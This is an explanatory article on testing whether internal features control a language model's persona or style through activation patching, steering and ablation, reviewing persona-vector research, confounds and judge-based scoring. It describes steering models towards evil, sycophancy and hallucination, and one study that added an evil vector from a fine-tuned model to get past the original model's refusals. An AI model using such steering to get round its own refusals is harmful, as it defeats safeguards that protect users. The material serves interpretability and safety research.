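# Testing whether an internal feature controls a language model's persona or style: activation patching and steering

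## What does it mean for a feature inside a model to control its persona?

A language model, a program that continues text, can answer the same question as a polite assistant, a sarcastic teenager or a pirate. Researchers want to know what inside the model causes the difference. A common proposal is that a single internal variable, called a *feature*, controls the model's persona or style. Activation patching and steering are the two main ways to test this. In both, the experimenter changes the numbers the model computes while producing its answer and observes the effect on the answer. This requires full access to the model's internals, so most published experiments use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

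The statement "the feature controls the persona" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a model works.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot, "Can I return this jacket?" The chatbot might give the same information in a formal style, such as "You may return the jacket within thirty days, provided that you have kept the receipt," or in a casual one, such as "Yep, just bring it back within thirty days, and hang on to the receipt!"

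To produce either answer, the model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers, and Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between tokens, so the position where the answer begins can draw on "jacket", "return" and the tone of the question. The MLP block transforms each token's list separately, often adding facts learned in training.

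Neither block overwrites the list of numbers. Each one adds its output to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the *residual stream*, and its value for one token at one layer is an *activation*, h. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The model chooses between "You" and "Yep" at the first token of the answer. Because the stream is a sum, anything an experimenter adds at layer 20 stays in it through later layers unless a later block cancels it.

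An activation in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, has 1,600 numbers. Single numbers ("neurons") tend to respond to unrelated things; *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to cats and to cars. One explanation, still a hypothesis for large models, is that a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Researchers therefore look for *directions*, which are vectors v in activation space along which a trait such as formality seems to vary. The *projection* v·h, which multiplies v and an activation h entry by entry and sums the results, gives the strength of the feature in h. This approach assumes that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues consider that assumption a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list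 counterexamples.

One way to find a direction is to subtract the mean activation on casual answers from the mean on formal ones. Another is to train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The SAE isn't trained to find formality in particular, so someone has to label a learned direction afterwards by inspecting the texts on which it is active. The label is a guess about what the direction does. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, therefore class SAEs as a correlational method whose findings still need a causal test.

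### Persona and style as scores

A test also needs a numerical measure of the persona. A *persona* is a recurring pattern of traits and self-presentation in a model's answers, and *style* is the manner of an answer as distinct from its content. Both can be measured with a written rubric. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona by a description in ordinary language and a rubric, and uses a second model to score each answer from 0 to 100. A judge of formality might give the first jacket answer 90 and the second 15 (invented numbers). The model's formality then means its average score over many questions.

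Researchers use "persona" and "style" loosely. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that recent work uses "persona" interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character", and they do not try to separate the terms. One of their four personas is "impolite", which is mostly a tone of voice. The list in *Steering at the Source* (2026) includes "evil", "humorous", "passionate" and "loser", so it mixes values, moods and a life history. Lu and colleagues distinguish more carefully, treating 275 roles separately from 240 traits. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) defines a style as anything that a representative collection of texts can distinguish, such as joy or anger, so evil would also count as a style given a suitable collection of evil texts.

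*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, uses a stricter notion of persona, which excludes patterns of behaviour that make no psychological sense. It also describes the "persona selection model", the theory that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that later training shifts the weight towards one of them, the helpful assistant. A character in this sense has values and a way of describing itself as well as a tone. If an experiment changes a formality score, it therefore shows an effect on formality, but showing a change in persona requires other scores too.

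### Four ways to change an activation

In an invented example, suppose the activation at some layer has just two numbers and averages (2, 1) when the model is about to answer casually and (5, 5) when it is about to answer formally. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of the casual average onto v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the projection of the formal average is 7. Now take one run in which the model is about to answer casually, with activation h = (2, 1).

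Replacing the activation is activation patching proper:

h ← h from the source run

The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt that leads to a formal answer and saves the activation, say (4, 7). The experimenter then runs the casual prompt, overwrites (2, 1) with (4, 7) at the same place and continues the run. The projection onto v rises from 2 to 8, but the patch also carries over any other differences between the two activations, because it replaces the part perpendicular to v as well. The choice of prompts therefore determines what the experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the model has to complete "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" traces where the model handles the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the sentence traces where it handles the language.

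Adding a multiple of the direction is steering:

h ← h + αv

With α = 5, the activation becomes (2 + 3, 1 + 4) = (5, 5). The projection rises by exactly 5, and the part at right angles to v does not change. Whether an α is large depends on the typical length of activations at that layer, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues state their steering strength as a fraction of that length.

Removing the direction, a form of ablation, subtracts whatever the activation has along v:

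h ← h − v(v·h)

Here v·h = 2, so the result is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does this at all 80 layers of its model, since a later layer could otherwise write the component back. Zero is not a neutral value in this example, because even casual answers have an average projection of 2. Removal therefore leaves the projection lower than it normally is for either kind of answer. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about setting whole activations to zero, arguing that zero has no special meaning and that the average over a dataset is a slightly more principled substitute.

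Capping changes the activation only when its projection passes a threshold τ. Lu and colleagues use it to set a floor:

h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

With τ = 4, the projection of 2 is too small by 2, so the formula adds 2v and gives (3.2, 2.6), whose projection is 4. The formula leaves an activation of (5, 5) unchanged because its projection, 7, is already above 4. Replacing min with max makes τ the maximum projection instead of the minimum.

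The reasoning behind these interventions comes from causal mediation analysis, which Judea Pearl formalised in 2001. In the standard illustration, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. The analysis estimates how much of the drug's effect on health runs through the aspirin. According to Mueller and colleagues, experiments that changed activations inside networks began to appear in 2017 and 2018, partly out of dissatisfaction with *probes*, small classifiers that detect information in activations without showing that the model uses it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, then applied mediation analysis to language models, with neurons as the mediators. In their worked example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time; with "man"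 in place of "nurse", the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%. To find how much one neuron contributes to that shift, they used what is now called activation patching, keeping "nurse" in the sentence but setting the neuron to the value it takes after "man".

Steering was developed for a different purpose, to control what a model writes without retraining it. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), Subramani and colleagues used optimisation to find a vector that would make an unmodified GPT-2 produce a given sentence, but every sentence needed a new search. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues instead computed a vector by subtraction, for example by subtracting the activations on "Hate" from those on "Love". Adding a wedding vector made this way to GPT-2-XL at the best layer raised the share of completions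 with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. Other groups published related methods the same year.

### Five claims in one sentence

When someone reports that a feature controls a model's formality, the report may mean any of the following.

1. The trait is readable from the activations. The projection v·h is higher before formal answers than before casual ones.
2. Adding the feature produces the trait. With αv in the stream, the chatbot writes "You may return the jacket" where it would have written "Yep".
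3. Removing the feature removes the trait. Without the component along v, the chatbot no longer answers formally even when the customer does.
4. Changing the feature changes little else. The return period is still thirty days and the answer is still in English.
5. The model's ordinary computation runs through the feature. With no experimenter involved, the customer's tone raises v·h, and later layers choose the formal wording because v·h is high.

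Readability is the easiest property to establish, but it is the weakest evidence that a feature controls the persona. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats the standard warning that a model may not use the information a probe can decode from it. The information may be there only incidentally, as a shop's sales receipts contain information about the weather.

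A feature can be enough to produce a trait without being necessary for it, and it can be necessary without being enough. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. If a chatbot answers formally when either of two features is high (an OR gate), raising one is enough to make it formal, but removing one has no effect while the other is still high. If it needs both features (an AND gate), removing either one ends the formality, but raising one has no effect while the other is low. Both arrangements occur in real models, including backup components that become active when an experimenter disables the main one.

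Papers often call these properties "sufficient", "necessary" and "specific", but the experiments show less than those words imply. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a feature sufficient if activating it improves the behaviour and necessary if suppressing it makes the behaviour worse, and notes that neither term is meant in the logical sense. Barez and colleagues have a much stricter test of sufficiency, in which they replace everything *outside* the component with reference values and the behaviour must persist. Adding αv to a model that is otherwise running normally is a far weaker test.

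"Specific" is worse, because it has two unrelated meanings. In the paper on low-resource languages, a feature is specific if comparable interventions, such as random directions of matched size, don't produce the effect. For Barez and colleagues, specificity is the share of an intervention's total effect that falls on the target behaviour. In an invented example, steering that moves formality by 40 points and two control behaviours by 5 each has a specificity of 40/50, or 0.8. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. Claim 4 uses the second meaning, which needs its own measurements, as a real counterpart of the jacket example shows. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) steered SAE features for informal language in nine languages, and about 90% of the completions stayed in the intended language. Most of the rest switched to English, more often when the steering pushed towards casual language.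 Whether 90% counts as "little else" depends on what the steering is for.

The two-number model also helps with the remaining claim, claim 5. We keep v = (0.6, 0.8) and the same averages, and assume that later layers depend only on the *first* number and that the answer is formal whenever that number is above 3.5. The second number records the length of the customer's message. In the experimenter's prompts, the formal customers happened to write longer messages, so both numbers rose together and v includes both.

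The first four claims all hold. Projections onto v are 2 before casual answers and 7 before formal ones. Adding 5v to (2, 1) gives (5, 5), and the answer turns formal. Removing v from (5, 5) gives (0.8, −0.6), and the answer turns casual. Neither intervention changes anything else, because nothing else depends on either coordinate. Now suppose one customer sends a short formal message, with activation (5, 1), and another sends a long casual one, with activation (2, 5). The first gets a formal answer at a projection of 3.8, and the second gets a casual answer at a projection of 5.2. The higher projection goes with the casual answer, so the model isn't using v·h, and the interventions worked because v overlaps with what the model does use.

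The vector v may be close enough for someone who only wants a more formal chatbot, but its error matters when the claim has to hold on new prompts. In the toy model, we can fix the error by using prompts in which length and formality vary independently. This is harder in a real model, where an activation has thousands of numbers and nobody has a list of everything that happened to vary with formality in the data. The inference can also fail in ways other than overlap. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector may act on several features at once, or produce its result through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

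## How is a candidate persona feature found, and how is the trait scored?

The direction v in the shop example was slightly wrong because the formal customers also happened to write longer messages. Mistakes like that enter early, when a researcher chooses which texts to compare or when answers are classified as formal or not. Much recent work on personas handles both steps with a method from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues. They tested it on two open-weight chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their main traits were evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts), with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

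### From a description to a vector

The method starts with a trait's name and a description in ordinary language. A language model uses these to write pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation), questions that invite the trait, and a scoring rubric. In an example for empathy from *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), the positive prompt calls for compassion and careful listening, and the negative prompt calls for detachment and attention to facts alone. One of the questions is how to support a friend who has just lost a job.

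The model under study then answers every question under every prompt. *Steering at the Source* reports that Chen and colleagues used five pairs of prompts and 20 questions, giving 100 answers for each side of the pairs.

Some of these answers will not do what the prompt asked, so a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each one from 0 to 100 for the trait. Karny and colleagues keep an answer to a positive prompt if it scores above 50 and an answer to a negative prompt if it scores below 50. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also drop incoherent answers. To see why the filter matters, suppose that a fraction p of the answers under the "evil" prompt are really refusals. Let a be the mean activation on the evil answers, r the mean on the refusals and n the mean on the negative set. Without a filter, the difference between the two sets is

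(1 − p)(a − n) + p(r − n)

The first term is the vector the researcher wants, but shorter. The second points from ordinary answers towards refusals, so steering with the sum would push the model partly towards refusing. In an extreme case reported in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), gpt-oss-20b would not produce positive examples when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so the researchers had no positive set.

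For each answer that survives, the researcher averages the activations over the answer's tokens, then averages over the answers in each set and subtracts:

v = mean over positive answers − mean over negative answers

This is the *persona vector*, and each layer has its own. Chen and colleagues tested every fourth layer and chose the one where steering worked best. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, that was layer 20 for most traits and layer 16 for hallucination. In Llama, it was layer 16. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a layer about halfway through the model without searching. A search needs different questions from the final test, because the layer with the best of several noisy results will look better than it is.

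### What Chen and colleagues found

Chen and colleagues first checked the vectors by steering the models with them. When they added the evil vector, the models began to talk about unethical acts. The sycophancy vector produced flattery, and the hallucination vector produced made-up information. They took these results to show a cause-and-effect relation between the vectors and the model's character.

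A later repetition by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Persona Dosing*, suggests that the relation is much stronger for some traits than for others. They built vectors with the same prompts and, following the original study, counted only steering strengths at which the answers averaged at least 75 for coherence. On Llama-3.1-8B, the highest trait scores were 63.6 for sycophancy, 57.3 for hallucination and only 4.7 for evil. They steered at layer 20 rather than the recommended 16, which may partly explain the low evil score, but the score on Qwen3-8B was similar, at 3.3.

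The second result is about monitoring. Chen and colleagues wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured the projection onto the persona vector before the model began its answer. The projection was higher when the answer turned out to be evil, sycophantic or hallucinated, so it predicted the persona in advance. Some of this relationship must come from the prompts, since encouraging evil in the prompt raises both the projection and the score. Predicting which of several answers under the *same* prompt will show the trait is a harder test.

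Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on datasets that induce bad traits, some of them indirectly. The worst content in one dataset was mistaken answers to maths problems, yet the model trained on it became more evil and sycophantic and hallucinated more. This resembles *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow harmful task leads to broadly harmful behaviour. Across the datasets, the change in a trait correlated strongly with the model's shift along that trait's vector.

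They then tried to prevent the change. Subtracting the vector after training reduced the trait but also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Adding the vector during training worked better, with little or no loss on MMLU. The reasoning is that if the added vector already pushes the model towards evil, the weights don't have to change to produce that push, and it disappears when the vector is no longer added.

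The vectors also helped to pick out risky training data. For a given dataset, the "projection difference" is

v · (mean activation on the dataset's answers) − v · (mean activation on the model's own answers)

with v scaled to length 1. Chen and colleagues computed this for samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations, and trained models on high-scoring, random and low-scoring samples. The high-scoring samples raised the trait more than random ones did, even after a language model had removed every sample that openly displayed it. Among the samples with high projections on the sycophancy vector were requests for romantic roleplay, which a human reader might not have flagged.

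In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the vectors are readable and can shift behaviour as expected. But they come from answers that already display the trait, so it isn't obvious that the same directions should *cause* the trait in a new answer. In its authors' summary, *Persona vectors* suggests that this works because a persona persists over many tokens, so showing it now predicts showing it shortly afterwards.

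### When the contrast contains more than the trait

Subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common and keeps everything else. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for the trait and one for answer length. If the positive answers average (3, 2) and the negative answers average (1, 1), the vector is (2, 1). Adding it raises the trait by 2 and also makes the answers longer. The judge's filter doesn't prevent this, because the judge scores only the trait. If the researcher instead selects answers so that both sets average 1.5 in length, the means become (3, 1.5) and (1, 1.5), and the vector is (2, 0).

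Real contrasts can be much messier than this. A formality pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a professional email about quarterly performance with a text message to a friend about the same quarter. The two also differ in medium, recipient and probably length. The empathy prompts above have the same problem. The negative prompt combines coldness with a request for facts, so a vector built from these prompts may partly encode giving fewer facts.

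Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much a skewed mix of topics can harm steering. They took ten concepts from a steering benchmark and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. They computed each concept's direction as its mean minus the average of all the concepts' means, which is similar to a persona vector. On the skewed data, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, where 1 would mean they were parallel, so topic accounted for roughly 72% (0.849²) of the vector's squared length. The steering score, which also counts fluency and instruction-following, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the topic component raised it to 0.583.

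That repair requires knowing about the topic in advance. Xenos and colleagues propose another that doesn't. It keeps only the directions along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do, and it scored 0.543 on the skewed data. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) controls the texts from the start, using 200 pairs of sentences per trait, matched for length, topic and syntax. But the model reads those sentences instead of writing them, so they may not resemble its own way of showing the trait.

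Matching the sets on length can also remove part of the style being studied, because formal answers may be longer due to their full clauses and polite qualifications. Calculation can't settle whether length is a confound or part of the trait, so the researcher has to decide what the trait includes before building the sets.

The text format used to elicit a trait can matter less than one might fear. Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited "evil" from the base model OLMo-3-7B in three formats, as a character description, a dialogue and a narrated story. The vector from each format steered the model in all three, with average gains of 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points over an unsteered score of 1.6, though the formats brought out different facets of evil. This agreement makes it less likely that a vector represents only a text format, such as dialogue, but it can't rule out a confound that all three formats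 share.

### Other ways to find a direction

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. It suits finding a persona only if the persona is among the largest sources of variation in the data, and often it isn't. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) looked for the Big Five, the standard personality traits in psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). At the last token, the directions of highest variance were almost perpendicular to the directions that best predicted the traits. PCA makes more sense when the researcher has made the persona vary a lot in the data. Lu and colleagues, for example, based their "Assistant Axis" on PCA of vectors for hundreds of roles.

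The weights of a probe trained to predict the trait also form a direction. For the classical linear probe, it is

w = Σ⁻¹(mean of positive set − mean of negative set)

where Σ describes how activations vary within each set. The factor Σ⁻¹ tilts the direction away from noisy coordinates, which helps prediction. But the direction that best *separates* two sets isn't necessarily the one that carries an activation from one to the other, so a probe can be a good detector and a poor steering vector. It also assumes that the labels vary independently of everything else, and will happily use length to predict formality if length works.

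A researcher can choose from the directions that a sparse autoencoder has already learned. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) uses an autoencoder trained on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and ranks its features by how much their mean activation differs between answers with and without a trait. This ranking uses the same kind of contrast as a persona vector and has the same confounds, although length may appear as a separate feature that the researcher can exclude. The method assumes that one or a few of the autoencoder's features represent the trait.

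If a model refuses to express a trait, researchers can extract the trait's direction from a fine-tuned variant instead. Zeng and colleagues extracted an evil vector from a fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss-20b and added it to the original model, which then expressed the trait. The remaining refusals appeared in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This approach assumes that fine-tuning left the rest of the activation space roughly unchanged. The vector may also capture other things the model learned from the fine-tuning data.

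Two studies each compared several of these methods on a single steering test. Jin and colleagues report the highest trait score with coherence at 75 or more, and Xenos and colleagues report the highest score with fluency and relevance both above 85%. All scores run from 0 to 100, but the two columns shouldn't be compared with each other because the tests differ. "RepE" (representation engineering) is a relative of PCA that starts from the contrast between high-trait and low-trait activations.

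| Direction | Jin and colleagues: evil, sycophancy, hallucination (Llama-3.1-8B / Qwen3-8B / Gemma-3-4B) | Xenos and colleagues: Big Five (Llama-3.1-8B / Qwen3-8B / Gemma-2-9B) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 66.9 / 67.7 / 60.7 |
| Difference of means | 41.9 / 64.0 / 68.2 | 75.2 / 77.2 / 77.2 |
| RepE | 18.5 / 31.4 / 40.3 | 68.8 / 71.8 / 75.8 |
| Linear separator | 31.7 / 58.6 / 50.2 | – |
| PCA on the trait's own examples | – | 79.6 / 81.2 / 72.7 |

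The difference of means is a reasonable default because it beats RepE everywhere and the linear separator in all three models where Jin and colleagues tried both. PCA does better for the Big Five in two of three models. These differences are large enough that a steering experiment may fail only because the researcher extracted the direction badly.

### Judges, classifiers and word counts

All of these comparisons depend on a score, usually from a language model given a rubric. Jin and colleagues have GPT-4.1-mini rate trait and coherence separately. Each score is the average of the numbers GPT-4.1-mini might have given, weighted by their probabilities. In a hypothetical case where it assigns 60% probability to 80 and 40% to 90, the answer scores 84.

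How well such judges agree with people depends on the task. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), two people scored 120 answers and agreed with each other 94.8% of the time, but with GPT-4.1-mini only 78.55% of the time. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), the task was to decide whether a written description of a model's behaviour matched a given persona, and the judge agreed with two people about as well as they agreed with each other. Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) was 0.67 and 0.53 between the judge and each person, and 0.55 between the two people.

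Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared 151 human raters with three judge models from different companies. Over five traits, the average correlation between human and judge scores was 0.51. For verbosity, the judges' scores correlated strongly with word count (r = 0.87), and the human scores much less so (r = 0.44). When a judge's scores for a trait depend on length this way, a length-contaminated vector could pass its own test, because steering makes the answers longer and the judge gives longer answers higher scores. The judges' scores for responsiveness, however, had little to do with length or formatting.

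A second judge is the usual safeguard. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked GPT-4.1-mini against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Zeng and colleagues had their main judge, gpt-oss-20b, and GPT-4.1-mini score the same steered answers from a third model, so that neither judge graded its own answers. The two judges produced similar curves for evil, sycophancy and hallucination as steering increased. Comparing judges can reveal errors specific to one of them but not errors they share, so some human ratings are still necessary.

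A trained classifier is cheaper and more repeatable. Xenos and colleagues score truthfulness and informativeness with two fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models, and one could train a formality classifier in the same way. This method relies on new answers resembling the classifier's training texts, which is doubtful for strongly steered answers. Counts of words or phrases are more transparent, but they can fail badly. Contreras counted phrases that typically mark a refusal, but human raters tended to consider models that used more of them *less* guarded (r = −0.42).

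### What a model reports and what it does

A model's answers to a personality questionnaire can be a poor guide to its behavior, though a questionnaire would be a simpler way to score a trait. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires to 12 chat models and also set them tasks from psychology that measure risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. About 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction known from humans, where chance would give 50%. When the researchers told models to be agreeable, the persona was clearly detectable from their questionnaire answers (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but not from their sycophancy (0.03, p = 0.67).

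One objection is that broad traits predict specific actions poorly in people too. In a follow-up by the same group, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards the exact behaviour in the task. When the questionnaire and task shared a conversation, the correlations were 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking, while no Big Five trait exceeded 0.07. The correlation for sycophancy collapsed in separate conversations, so it seems to have depended on the model seeing its own earlier answers.

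Contreras addressed another objection, that human traits may be the wrong vocabulary for language models, by writing 300 questionnaire items about behaviour such as unnecessary refusals and unrequested disclaimers. The 25 models answered consistently, but their self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of what they wrote. So even if a steered model starts describing itself as warm, the warmth of its other answers still has to be measured.

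Even ratings of those other answers can mislead. Sun and Zhang (*Persona Vectors in Games*, 2026) built a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B using the standard method and had the model play six economic games. They recorded a rating by GPT-4.1-mini, the projection onto the vector, and the model's actual choice, such as how many of its 100 dollars it gave away.

Under ordinary prompts, rating and projection rose together when the prompt encouraged altruism. Prompts that encouraged selfishness gave about the same results as no prompt. Either the model is already selfish by default, or selfishness isn't simply the opposite end of the altruism direction.

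Sun and Zhang then steered the model by adding the vector. This raises the projection by construction, so the rating and the choice are the informative measures. In the Dictator Game, where the other player has no say, the average gift rose from 15 dollars to 55. In a game about making amends for an earlier loss, the altruism rating tripled at the strongest setting, while the amount offered grew by only half. Strong steering *away* from altruism increased the offers in two games.

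A vector for forgiveness produced the sharpest split between the model's wording and its choices. As Sun and Zhang increased the steering, GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers as more forgiving in every game, but in several games the model's choices became less forgiving. In one of these, where the other player had earlier betrayed the model's trust, the steered model wrote at length about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious 30 dollars or so. The unsteered model was more inclined to sympathise with the other player and consider what a larger investment might bring. The study covers one model, and GPT-4.1-mini both rated the answers and extracted the choices, but a dollar amount is much less open to interpretation than tone. A shop that wanted a more lenient chatbot would have to count the refunds it grants as well as score the wording of its replies.

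## How does activation patching show where a persona takes effect?

A persona vector summarises whole answers, so it does not show where in the model's computation a persona in the instructions changes the answer. Activation patching can narrow this down to particular layers and tokens if the experimenter has two prompts that differ only in the persona.

Suppose the shop's chatbot receives the system prompt "You are a formal assistant" in one run and "You are a casual assistant" in another, and the customer asks about the jacket in both. The experiment has five steps.

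1. Run the model on the formal prompt and save its activations at every layer and token.
2. Run it on the casual prompt and record how strongly it prefers "Yep" to "You" as the first word of the answer.
3. Run the casual prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. Later layers compute as usual.
4. Record how far the preference has moved towards "You".
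5. Repeat for every layer and token of interest.

This gives a grid of effects, and two of its corners are known in advance. Patching the residual stream at the word "casual" before the first layer makes the run identical to the formal run, because that word was the only difference. Patching the last token after the last layer also gives the formal run's output, because the model computes the next word from that activation alone. From the rest of the grid, the experimenter can learn at which layers the difference leaves the persona word and reaches the position where the answer begins.

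To locate the effect more precisely, the experimenter can replace the output of just one attention block, MLP block, or attention head. An attention block contains many heads that run in parallel, each moving its own information between tokens.

### Restoring a style and breaking it

By convention, the run that shows the behaviour of interest, here the formal run, is "clean" and the other is "corrupted". *Denoising* copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is enough to restore the formal style. *Noising* copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the model needs the original activation to stay formal.

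Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. When formality depends on two components, noising them one at a time finds both if both are needed (an AND gate), while denoising them one at a time finds both if either is enough (an OR gate).

Denoising can also make a late component seem responsible for what earlier components computed. In one toy example, a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", because the saved output comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Restoring the head alone does not. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words. So a layer that restores a persona when patched may only be passing on what earlier layers computed.

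Noising also has a limitation, because the backup components mentioned earlier can compensate for the component being disrupted. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component seemed less important but was still detectable.

### The recovery score

Before the model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a *logit*. The usual measure of a patch is the logit difference, here the logit of "You" minus the logit of "Yep". In an invented example, the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the patch:

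recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

The patch has closed three quarters of the gap. A score above 1 means the patch overshot, and a negative score means it made the answer even more casual.

Logits suit this purpose because each block adds its output to the residual stream, and the logit difference is roughly a linear function of the stream. Probabilities are less suitable because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still, because it registers a component's effect only when that effect changes whether the answer is correct.

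The logit difference can rise even when a patch only damages the model and restores none of its formal style. If the damaged model no longer prefers either word, the difference goes from −2 to 0, which gives a recovery score of 2/6, or 0.33. Looking at the two logits separately helps to catch this.

*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) tested how rewording a prompt changes the stance a model takes. In the larger models, patching the output of a single attention or MLP block mostly moved answers back to neutral rather than restoring the original stance. Patching the combined output of a whole layer at the answer position restored it better. This replaces everything the model has computed at that position so far, whereas a single block only adds to it, and other blocks can undo what it adds.

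### Sixteen identities and a multiple-choice exam

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, applied the method to personas in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and ran further tests on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. They used a system prompt to give the model a persona, such as a good student, and then had it answer the roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in the MMLU benchmark.

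The 16 identities came in four groups of four: racial (such as Asian and British), colour-based (such as White and Black), positive (such as good and sharp) and negative (such as bad and dumb). Each identity is a single token, so two persona prompts differ at exactly one token position. "Helpful assistant" was the neutral baseline.

Poonia and Jain formed ten pairs from these identities, including good and bad, White and Black, good and sharp, and baseline and Asian. For each pair, they took the questions that the first identity answered correctly and the second incorrectly, then patched activations from the first run into the second, a method called denoising. Their score is the change in the correct answer's logit minus the average change over all four options. For example, a hypothetical patch that raises the correct logit by 1.5 and the average by 0.5 scores 1. A patch can therefore also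 score well by lowering the logits of the wrong answers.

Poonia and Jain first replaced the output of one block at all token positions. In the 16-layer 1B model, the effect was consistently highest for the MLP blocks in layers 1–3 and the attention blocks in layers 9–11, across all ten pairs. The 3B model gave similar results. Qwen also had high scores at its 18th MLP block and first attention block, but they don't explain why.

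They then patched the MLP blocks only at the identity token. In the first MLP layer, this worked almost as well as patching every position. In later layers the effect quickly faded.

Poonia and Jain also separated each block's direct effect on the final logits, through the residual stream, from its indirect effect, through changes to what later blocks compute. To measure the direct effect, they took the corrupted run and, just before the final normalisation step, subtracted the block's corrupted output from the residual stream and added its clean output, which was too late to affect any other block. They then subtracted this direct effect from the total to get the indirect effect. Only MLP blocks near the end of the model had any direct effect, so the early ones must influence the answer through later blocks.

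Poonia and Jain conclude that early MLP blocks turn the identity word into a richer representation, which middle-layer attention heads then use to shape the answer. In the 1B model, they found eight heads with strong positive effects and four with strong negative ones. Several of these attended more to racial identities than to other identities. That attention fell when MLP activations from a "good" run replaced those of an "Asian" run. This supports the proposed link between the MLP blocks and the heads, although they inspected the attention patterns by hand on five questions per subject. *Path patching*, in which a patch reaches only one chosen later component, would test the link more directly.

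### How much persona was there to locate?

The personas had a tiny effect on the answers. On average, the model gave the correct answer 0.0027 less probability under the negative identities than under the positive ones, about a quarter of a percentage point. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) because there were so many questions.

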